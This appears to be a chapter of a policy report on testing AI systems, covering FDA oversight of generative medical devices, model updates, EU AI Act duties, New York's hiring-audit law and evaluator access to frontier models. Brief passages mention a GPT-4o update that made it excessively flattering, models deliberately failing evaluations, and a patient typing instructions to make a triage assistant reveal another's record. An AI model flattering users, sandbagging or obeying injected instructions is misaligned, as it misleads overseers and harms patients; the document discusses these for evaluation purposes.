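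### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. According to Mondaq (2026), the reasoning is that testing before sale probably can't capture everything that a device with variable outputs will do, especially if its underlying model may change. Makers might periodically repeat the benchmarks against preset thresholds, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

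Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. She also thinks the agency may need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring, a question the FDA has left open.

There is a good case for the trade when a device gives advice about a rash. A wrong answer usually does little harm, the patient can see that a recommended cream isn't working, and the maker can correct the device. Delay would also deprive people of help. Monitoring could even provide better evidence than a trial, because it covers the people who actually use the device.

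The case weakens quickly as harm becomes rarer and more severe. Suppose a device that advises on insulin has 100,000 conversations a month and makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000. If clinicians review a random 1,000 conversations a month, they would take ten months on average to find the first error. By then, about 100 patients would have received dangerous advice. The maker could review more conversations, or release the device to a small, closely monitored group and add patients only as error-free results accumulate. Staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect, though it doesn't make the early patients any safer. Regulators would also have to enforce the monitoring, since a maker who already has permission to sell gains little from finding faults. Monitoring matters most in the first months, since nearly half of the recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance.

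The kind of uncertainty also matters. If a device is clearly harmless but may not help, patients who buy it risk mainly their money and time, provided they don't give up a better treatment. If it might kill them, the early patients become the subjects of an experiment, and they should at least know that.

The trade is very hard to defend when nobody could reverse the harm. A developer can withdraw a faulty symptom checker, but it can't recall weights it has published or weapon instructions that a user has already copied. Developers should still monitor use, because this might catch some attackers before they succeed. But monitoring can't make up for missing evidence about the danger, because only the attack itself would settle the question.

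## Models that change faster than they can be tested

By the time the clinic finishes a trial of its chat window, the vendor may have replaced the model and the clinic may have rewritten the model's instructions. Any edit technically produces a different system, but a practical rule is that a test result still applies unless the change could plausibly have altered what the testers measured. Correcting a spelling mistake, for example, wouldn't justify repeating the trial. The same change can therefore invalidate a domain trial but not a capability evaluation, or the reverse.

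### What a change does to a test result

Crowell & Moring lists the model, the prompts, the safeguards and the user interface among the parts of a generative AI device that may change. Another is *retrieval*, in which the system looks up documents, such as treatment guidelines, and passes them to the model with the user's question. The table adds tools and users, and gives the likely effect of each change on the two kinds of test.

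| What changes | Domain trial | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Void until someone retests, because any answer may differ | A finding of "no dangerous capability" is void |
| Prompts | Can be void, since wording affects what the system asks and advises | Usually stands, because evaluators write their own prompts |
| Tools | Void if the tool affects decisions | Can be void, because tools add abilities |
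| Retrieval | Can be void, for example if the guidelines change | Usually stands, unless the documents contain rare expertise |
| Safeguards | Can be void if the system starts refusing proper questions | Stands if evaluators had switched the safeguards off, but they must test the safeguards again |
| Users | Can be void even if the software is identical | Stands for the model's own ability, but not for an uplift trial |

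The clinic doesn't control all of these. Hall Render notes that a vendor's model may influence what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats answers. If the vendor tightened its filters, the chat window might stop answering questions about overdoses, even though nobody at the clinic had changed it. A vendor can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

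If a model has broken into a practice network during a capability evaluation, the same model with the same tools can presumably do it again. But a failure can go out of date even if the model never changes, because other people may invent better tools and prompts. Clymer and colleagues therefore asked developers to leave a margin for a year of such improvements.

A domain trial can also go out of date while the software stays the same, for example when a new virus changes the likely cause of a cough. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules, makers must verify a released device again only when its design changes. A generative device's performance could drift without a design change.

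An update can change a model's behaviour in important ways without changing its overall score. Suppose the old and new versions each give bad advice in 50 of 1,000 test cases, but only 20 of those cases are the same. The error rate is still 5 per cent, but the new version gives bad advice in 30 cases that the old one got right. Nurses who had learned where the old version went wrong wouldn't know to look for these new errors. Testers should therefore compare the versions case by case.

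### A twelve-month trial and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

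The table compares that pace with a twelve-month trial, assuming that every lead lasts exactly seven weeks and that a journal takes six months to publish the results.

| Week | Stage of the trial | Model in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Investigators fix the version and enrol the first patient | 1st |
| 26 | They have enrolled most of the patients | 4th |
| 39 | Enrolment ends and follow-up continues | 6th |
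| 52 | Follow-up ends | 8th |
| 78 | The journal publishes the results | 12th |

The seven-week figure measures change across the industry, not how often any one product changes. A new leader often comes from a different company, and a clinic that stays with its vendor might use one version throughout the trial. The clinic's product could also change every week while the same model led the index. A higher score also doesn't guarantee better advice about chest pain. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and that scores may shift slightly as new data are added, even for models whose own results have not changed.

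The industry's pace matters more for dangerous capabilities than for intended use, because a clinic has to rebuild and retest its product before it can change models, while a criminal can switch to a better one the same day. Evaluators can also work faster than clinical investigators. OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that GPT-6 Astra had a Critical cyber capability after announcing that it could not rule one out. That would use up about half of a seven-week lead.

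### Locked versions and planned changes

The simplest remedy for a medical device is to lock it, so that the maker tests one version and sells only that version until it has tested another. If the device uses an outside vendor's model, the maker can *pin* the model by paying for a dated copy that the vendor promises not to alter. Locking means the test results still apply to the product being sold, but it also preserves the product's faults. A maker who finds that its skin cancer software misses cancers on dark skin should not have to wait for a new review before correcting it.

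Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA authorises certain future changes in advance, along with the tests that each must pass, so the maker can introduce them without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the agency's policy, and the current version dates from August 2025.

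One of the guidance's examples is software that assesses skin lesions from smartphone photographs. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains what a plan must contain. For the skin software, the process might run as follows:

1. The maker describes each planned change, such as supporting more phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. It states whether updates will be automatic and whether every customer will get the same one.
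2. It writes a protocol for making and testing the change. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and the conditions for withdrawing a faulty update. It also includes checks that the software's other functions have not become worse.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
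5. After authorisation, the maker makes a change and runs the agreed tests. If the update passes, the maker records the change, releases the update and tells users what is different.
6. If the update fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

The plan would not allow the maker to add heat imaging or to offer the software directly to patients. The maker would need a new submission for those changes and for most changes to the plan itself. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device, which is illegal.

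The FDA counts an authorised plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so in effect it has reviewed both a version of the software and a rule for replacing it. This is a sensible way to define a product that is meant to improve, provided the rule prevents small losses in accuracy from adding up. If each update could be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the version before it, the software could be 10 points worse after ten updates without ever failing a test. To prevent this, the maker should compare every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed. The law applies a similar safeguard when another company claims that its new device is equivalent to an older one with a plan. The company must compare its device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan.

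A maker can also get an unacceptable version through testing by trying often enough. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable version 5 per cent of the time, a maker who submits 20 such versions to independent tests has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If every test uses the same data, the maker may gradually fit the software to those cases. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals. Ballard Spahr adds that the maker should keep the test data out of reach of the people who train the model.

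### Updates from an outside vendor

These plans work best for changes that a maker can describe narrowly. A new foundation model could alter every answer the clinic's chat window gives, and the clinic might know little about it beforehand. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA asked in its August 2026 discussion paper what should happen when a maker can't fully specify changes in advance. It also asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes by an outside model developer. Arnold & Porter reports that the options for handling changes range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before each change.

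Covington says a device maker might learn of a vendor's update through contracts and technical controls, among other ways. National Law Review advises makers to use their contracts to secure timely notice and access to safety information. The confidential files that the FDA has proposed for model developers could include a commitment to announce updates. But filing one would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective.

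A maker can also check for changes itself by *re-benchmarking*, which means repeating the product's pre-release tests and comparing the results with the original pass marks. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch unannounced changes to a vendor's model. Suppose the chat window normally answers 475 of 500 test questions acceptably, and random variation usually moves that number by about 5 or less. If an update reduced the score to 450, the maker would know by the next morning. A fall to 470 could easily be chance, so the maker would need many nights of results to be sure the fall was real. Nightly tests are therefore a cheap way to detect large changes, but they can't replace evidence about how patients respond to the answers.

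### When developers test a frontier model again

Developers of frontier models decide in advance which events will make them repeat their evaluations. In METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for company policies, developers define trigger points for quick tests and for full evaluations, both during development and after release. An earlier version also has sections on reassessing a model after "material changes" and on "safely derived" models.

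Developers can retest a model on set dates, after a certain amount of additional training or after particular events, but each of these triggers misses some dangers. A developer that tested only after a large increase in training would overlook a new hacking tool that made an existing model far more capable. Testing every six months would detect the tool's effect, but perhaps five months late. An event, such as giving a model access to new tools, is a better trigger for that danger, provided someone recognises its importance.

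The European Union's voluntary code for developers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also calls for evaluations throughout a model's life. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes in *EU's General Purpose AI Code* that developers run lighter tests at trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and monitor it afterwards. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

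The code also lets developers skip the independent evaluation it normally requires if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Under a related exception, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers need not publish summaries of their safety reports for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

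Relying on a predecessor's evaluation is reasonable for a smaller model that does worse on every relevant test, especially if the predecessor was far below the threshold. It is riskier for a model with roughly equal scores, especially if the benchmark is saturated. Even two versions of Mythos Preview differed in an important way, since only the newer one completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. A developer can also end up comparing each model only with the one before it, and not with the model that outsiders examined. As with medical devices, developers should compare each new model with the one that had the full evaluation.

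### Trials that change with the model

In an *adaptive trial*, investigators change the trial as it runs, following rules they set beforehand. They might stop giving patients a drug that is clearly failing. In a *platform trial*, they go further, adding and dropping treatments while keeping one protocol and one control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of COVID-19 treatments this way.

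A chain of clinics could run a platform trial of an AI tool, randomising some clinicians to use the current version and others to work without it. When a new version arrived, the investigators would add it to the trial and retire the old one. They would compare each version only with control patients from the same weeks, because a version introduced in the malaria season would otherwise look worse than it was.

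How well such testing could keep up with new versions depends on the outcome measured. Penda's clinics enrolled about 800 patients a week, or 400 in each group. If a tool reduced serious prescribing errors from 10 to 8 per cent, investigators would need about 3,200 patients per group, by the usual formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Enrolling them would take eight weeks. Detecting a further reduction by a new version, from 8 to 7 per cent, would take about 10,900 patients per group and 27 weeks. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent would take about three and a half years. All three comparisons would take longer in practice, because each clinician treats many patients.

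A platform trial could therefore keep evidence about common errors fairly current, but it would be too slow for rarer outcomes or for ranking successive versions. Investigators could get round this by pooling the versions, randomising clinicians either to have the tool, with whatever updates its maker released, or to go without it. A clinic could learn from the result whether subscribing had been worthwhile on average, which is close to what a buyer wants to know. The result would not show that the latest version was safe, and one bad update could go unnoticed in the average.

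Platform trials also need people who will keep working without AI, and METR had trouble finding programmers who would. Uplift trials have a further problem, since their participants are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory.

### Whether ageing makes trials futile

Some people argue that trials are futile because a trial measures one version of a product and customers use a later one. The oncologist Vinay Prasad makes a similar complaint about studies in which doctors grade the answers of several chatbots, writing that the chatbots have all changed by the time such a study appears. Innolitics calls a study done before sale a "snapshot" of one version and one group of patients, and would rather companies spent the money on monitoring.

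Some results soon went out of date. METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, but this had probably stopped being true within a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in Zero Energy were a poor guide to its successor's performance. Anyone who relied on Michigan's figures for Epic's first sepsis model would also have misjudged the second.

But a trial also produces findings about people, and these may stay true for longer than findings about a model. In the Oxford study, people left out symptoms and misjudged advice when using chatbots from three companies, which suggests that the problems were not specific to one model. The three models were from roughly the same generation, however, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether the problems persist.

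Sepsis alerts are somewhat better evidence because researchers examined two versions. Most patients flagged by Epic's first model did not have sepsis, and the same was true of the improved version. A hospital that had learned from the first version to expect false alarms would have been right to expect them from the second.

The control group's results don't depend on the model. Treatment failures were so rare at Penda's clinics without AI that no later version of the model could prevent many of them. This will remain true until the clinics' patients or their ordinary care change.

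Prasad still wants hospitals to run trials that randomise patients to care with or without AI and measure deaths within 30 days or length of stay. He writes that he has yet to see such a study, although the randomised trial of sepsis alerts measured something similar.

The futility argument also gives no reason to trust the new version. An untested successor with better benchmark scores may well help patients more than the tested model did, but the Oxford results are a reason not to assume so. A hospital can keep using the tested version while it runs the new one silently, and switch once it has compared the two on its own patients.

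## Dividing the duty to test between developers and deployers

A hospital can compare a new version with the old one only if it knows that the version has changed and has staff to study the results. Many hospitals would need help with both. Who should run a test depends on three things:

- *Knowledge of the model*: how the developer trained it, what it can do without its filters, and when it will change.
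- *Knowledge of the setting*: who uses the product, what they do with its answers, and what happens to them afterwards.
- *Power to change the product*, without which a bad result leads to no repair.

Usually the developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting. Several organisations may share the power to change the product. A developer can retrain the model. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can rewrite the product's instructions and filters but can't alter the model's weights. A hospital that buys the product can usually only change how its staff use it, or switch it off.

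Researchers have divided their work along similar lines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on a system in its context of use "downstream" safety, and work on dangers that don't depend on one application "upstream" safety.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that companies and governments were looking for safety in the wrong place. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. One of its examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument has five steps:

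1. Whether a text does harm depends on how someone uses it. An email that asks a colleague to click a link before a deadline may be honest or a trap, and the words can be identical.
2. The facts that separate the two cases lie outside the model, in this example on the web page behind the link.
3. An attacker can hide those facts by asking the model only for the email.
4. The model can't refuse the attacker without also refusing honest customers, such as marketers.
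5. Changes to the model alone therefore can't prevent misuse, and most defences must be elsewhere, for example in software that scans incoming email.

They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Similarly, someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary laboratory work, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped him would be to make it refuse all bioengineering requests.

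The fourth step is very convincing for emails but less so for weapons. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons leave most of biology alone. They won't stop every attacker, but they can make an attacker's work harder with only modest disruption to other users. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make whatever the user's purpose.

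Their argument is also about where to put defences, which is a separate question from where to test. They wanted red teams to look for new abilities that attackers could use, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack, to give defenders early warning. This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which somebody has to run on the model. They also recommended measuring *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but somebody has to repeat that measurement as models improve.

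Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or in the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The case for testing the model is clearest for abilities that carry over to every product built on it. If 200 firms built on a model that is skilled at hacking and each tested for that skill, they would do the same work 200 times. Most couldn't switch off the model's safeguards, and few could build a test like AISI's Zero Energy network. Having the developer, or an institute with access to the model, run the test once is much cheaper.

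Developers also have reason to test for some ordinary faults. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that one model's failures could spread to hundreds of applications. If a model often confuses milligrams with micrograms, its developer could discover this once and warn every firm that uses the model in a medical product.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that helps to divide the work by assigning a duty to the *least cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the harm comes from a model's skill at hacking, that party is probably the developer. If a nurse overlooks a warning on a crowded screen, it is probably the hospital or the firm that designed the screen.

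Their essay makes an exception for people's overreliance on flawed medical advice, where it says studying models makes sense. The Oxford trial suggests otherwise, since chatbots alone identified conditions far more often than people using them did. Medical advice may be a better example of their thesis than misuse is.

### A triage assistant on another company's model

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant for its emergency department. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the assistant suggests to a nurse how soon each should see a doctor. A small firm, the *product maker*, built the assistant on a large developer's model.

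| Test | Who is best placed to run it | How everyone could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the finished assistant | The product maker | The maker relies on the model's scores in medical examinations |
| Performance with this hospital's patients | The hospital, with the maker's help | The hospital relies on a trial that the maker ran elsewhere |
| Dangerous capability | The developer, and the maker if it adds tools or training | The developer tests the model before the maker adds them |
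| Effect of an update to the model | The maker, after notice from the developer | The developer sends no notice, or the maker's tests include too few patients like the hospital's |

The local test can require clinicians to judge thousands of cases. Suppose the maker's trial, in a large city hospital, found that the assistant recognised 95 per cent of urgent patients. The new hospital's patients are older, and many speak another language at home. To estimate the rate among them to within about 4 percentage points, the hospital would need about 114 urgent patients (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.04²). If 1 patient in 20 is urgent, clinicians would have to judge about 2,280 cases. A hospital that sees 100 patients a day could collect these in 23 days of silent running, but one that sees 20 a day would need nearly four months.

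Both parties can overlook other tests. The maker might connect the assistant to the hospital's records to look up a patient's medicines. The developer has tested the model's skill at hacking and the maker has tested the advice, but perhaps neither has tested whether a patient could type instructions that make the assistant reveal someone else's record. The maker should run this test, because it created the danger by adding the connection.

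After a mistake, the three organisations may also disagree about the cause. If the assistant rates a heart attack as a minor complaint, the fault could be in the model, the maker's instructions or an out-of-date list of medicines in the hospital's records. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about an outside model's training and design makes it difficult to attribute errors to the device itself. A log of the patient's words, the records consulted, the instructions and the model's version would let investigators rerun the case and change one part at a time. They would need to repeat each test several times because the model's answers vary.

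Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for supplying products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". She also thought hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to all three organisations. It calls the product maker a *provider* and the hospital a *deployer*. Most of the product duties below apply only to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, and in certain regulated products. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to National Law Review, postponed the rules for these systems.

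| | Developer of a general-purpose model | Maker of a high-risk product | Deployer of a high-risk product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Document how it tested the model; if the model poses "systemic risk", also evaluate and reduce that risk | Test before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and consider foreseeable misuse | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative; public bodies and some others also assess effects on fundamental rights |
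| Information | Tell product makers what the model can and can't do | State the product's accuracy and limits in its instructions | Tell the maker and the authorities about risks and serious incidents |
| During use | Report serious incidents, if the model poses systemic risk | Monitor the product and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the product, monitor it and keep its logs |
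| Starting date | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | The same dates as for the maker |

The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards that makers need to demonstrate compliance were not going to be ready by the original date of August 2026. CMS, another law firm, also mentions delays in setting up national authorities. If a hospital bought the assistant in early 2027, the Act would already apply to the underlying model, but its high-risk rules would not yet cover the product itself. The maker would still have to provide clinical evidence under the EU's separate law on medical devices.

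The maker would also have to work out which date applies. The Act lists emergency triage among its stand-alone high-risk uses, but triage software can also be a medical device. Describing the product modestly might not reduce the maker's duties. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that when AI is part of a regulated product, it can be classed as high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, as well as its stated purpose.

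This division is a fairly good match for what each of the three parties knows. The developer evaluates severe dangers, the maker tests the intended use, and information should pass both ways along the chain. But the Act does not require the hospital to measure the assistant's accuracy on its own patients before relying on it. The hospital must monitor the assistant, but it may not notice that the assistant misses urgent cases among older patients unless somebody compares the assistant's suggestions with what happened to those patients.

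The Act also depends on a sensible threshold for systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised policymakers for choosing a threshold ten times higher "rather arbitrarily", and the same criticism applies here. A model below the Act's threshold might also be dangerous if it has good tools, although the European Commission can still designate it as posing a systemic risk.

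A hospital that uses a general chatbot to rank emergency patients may unexpectedly take on the maker's duties. The EU AI Act treats the hospital as the provider because it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. This rule is reasonable, since nobody else has tested the chatbot for that job. A small hospital probably couldn't meet those duties, so the rule may mainly give hospitals a reason to buy a product that someone has already tested.

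### The FDA's proposal

The FDA's discussion paper would place most of the burden on the product maker. The maker would put the finished device through the competency assessment and be responsible for the result, even if an outside developer had caused a fault. The model's developer would send the FDA information about the model in a confidential *Foundation Model Device Master File*. Makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission, and FDA reviewers would read it alongside each maker's test results.

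According to Hall Render, a file might cover the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its performance on medical benchmarks and for particular groups of patients, and its safeguards. One file could serve many devices, which would save developers and device makers from preparing the same information again for each one. Hall Render's list does not include tests of whether the model could help with hacking or weapons, so the hospital's assistant could pass through FDA review without anyone at the agency having seen such tests.

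Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compared the file with an arrangement for gel capsules. The capsule's manufacturer may want to keep its recipe secret, but the FDA needs to know the ingredients to assess a drug that uses the capsule. The comparison explains the secrecy well, but unlike a capsule, which has one simple job, a model behaves differently depending on each maker's instructions and may change with the next update.

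Secrecy can also keep product makers from testing for a model's known weaknesses. If the file shows that the model does badly with patients who make many spelling mistakes, the FDA's reviewers would know this, but the maker might not, and so might not test for it. The EU's approach is better in this respect because developers must give product makers enough information to understand the model's limits. The FDA could get a similar result by asking for a short list of known weaknesses that makers are allowed to read.

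Developers may also decline to file anything. The FDA acknowledged their "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics) and asked what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers could attract customers by making FDA review easier for them. This might persuade a developer that wants to sell to device makers, but one that earns most of its money elsewhere would have little reason to reveal its training data.

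Congress may change part of this arrangement. In November 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Faster review would help a maker that has to adapt to a new model, if it learns about the model in time.

### What small hospitals and distant developers can do

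The FDA also asked how to divide monitoring after sale among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others, Arnold & Porter reports. The American College of Radiology has asked the agency to set requirements for validation at each site, according to RAPS. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes universal monitoring rules and told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm patients and innovation, MedTech Dive reports.

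Owens said that academic medical centres like hers examine AI tools closely themselves. A small hospital with no data scientists would find this much harder. A law requiring every hospital to run a full local trial might lead small ones to do it badly or go without useful products. But if the law exempted small hospitals entirely, nobody would check how the tools perform on the patients who differ most from those in the maker's trial.

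Hospitals could share the work. Ten small hospitals that each see 20 patients a day could together collect 114 urgent cases in under two weeks. The college suggests that regulators use existing registries and monitoring programmes, and these could organise the pooling for radiology. But each hospital would contribute only about 11 urgent patients, too few to show reliably that the assistant does worse at any one hospital. The maker could supply the test software and pay for clinicians' time, since it profits from the sale and can use the results to improve the product. Each hospital would still have to check its own equipment and routines, such as whether nurses see the assistant's warnings.

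Developers can fairly object that they can't test every use of their models because they don't know how thousands of customers use them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can often learn about some of these uses from the requests it receives. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to identify misuse afterwards from an account's many requests than to judge each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. But a hospital may forbid the developer to read its patients' conversations, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't see how other people use their copies.

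## What makes a test or audit independent

If the maker of a hospital's triage assistant pays the clinicians who check it, the hospital may reasonably wonder how far to trust their verdict. Bringing in outsiders would help, but outsiders can depend on a company in several ways. Independence has at least five parts:

- *Payment*: who pays the testers, and whether their pay depends on the result
- *Questions*: who decides what to test and what counts as passing
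- *Access*: what the testers can see and do, and for how long
- *Publication*: whether they can publish without the company's permission
- *Consequences*: what has to happen after a bad result

University researchers might take no money from the maker and publish whatever they found, but with only the public version of the assistant, they might never learn why it made a mistake. A firm hired by the maker might see everything but have to keep it secret. Payment is the easiest part of independence to check. Industry led 32 of the 34 registered device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

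Audits seem to be better when outsiders do them. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of auditors in New York City, cites research from other fields in which independent auditors tended to do better work than a company's own staff or contractors. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a companion study, cites research on air pollution in which some outside auditors, as well as the firms themselves, reported false data.

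### Audits, evaluations and red teams

In an *audit*, someone checks whether a product or company meets criteria fixed beforehand. Two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how to use New York City's law to derive such criteria for hiring software. The auditor would calculate bias figures and also examine how the company controls the risk of bias and decides which harms to reduce first.

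An *exploratory evaluation* tries to find out what a system can do, without a pass mark, and the evaluators change their approach as they go. This is how AISI discovered that models could find routes through its Zero Energy network that the designers had not planned. An auditor with a checklist would probably have missed those routes.

A company that invites a red team usually chooses both the attackers and their targets, and can keep the results to itself. The exercise may make the product much safer, but outsiders can't treat a lack of published problems as evidence of safety, because they don't know what the team tried.

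### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools must hire an auditor every year, post the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each racial group and sex, and for combinations of the two. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so it lets an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 keep using the tool.

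This is much less than domain validation. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 but be useless for finding good workers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether auditors should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, including the people who act on the scores.

In late 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as job applicants would. According to *Null Compliance*, they and the researchers found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 published audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

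These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

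The published results also look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, although auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This doesn't prove that employers hide bad results, but they have a reason to. Posting a bad ratio could lead to an expensive discrimination case, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

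The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it barely specifies who is qualified to do the work. The 16 people interviewed for *Auditing Work* disagreed about what counted as an independent auditor. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit. Some auditors also sold advice to the clients they audited, while US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

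Access to data was also a problem, because the law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software's vendor often holds the data and has no duty to share it. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's data "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed audits posted by 32 companies and flagged one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city had received only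 two complaints in two years. Its helpline operators correctly routed only 3 of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about the law. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more reviews on its own initiative.

### What each level of access can support

Outside evaluators of frontier models usually depend on the developer for access before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, which cover the model itself, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

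| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | They can question the model, including versions without safety training, read its reasoning and switch off filters. They learn basic facts about its training and safeguards. | They can prove a danger by finding it. If they find none, they can give only basic reassurance. |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | They can train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. They learn how the developer ran its own tests. | They can estimate the model's greatest ability more reliably and judge how well its safeguards withstand attack. |
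| AL3 ("white-box") | They can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations and read the developer's full test reports. | They have the best chance of exposing hidden abilities or deliberate failure, and can check the developer's claims against its records. |

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators with AL1 access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With AL2 access, they could write out the answer and calculate its probability from the probabilities of its words. But this covers only the wordings they think of, and the model might express the same dangerous information in thousands of ways.

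All three levels allow at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual tests have often been shorter. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their access was too short to meet even the lowest level. Evaluators with so little time can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

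An evaluator's access to information can also be limited. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The assurance had some value, but METR could not verify it. An evaluator with AL3 access could have compared the two sets of results.

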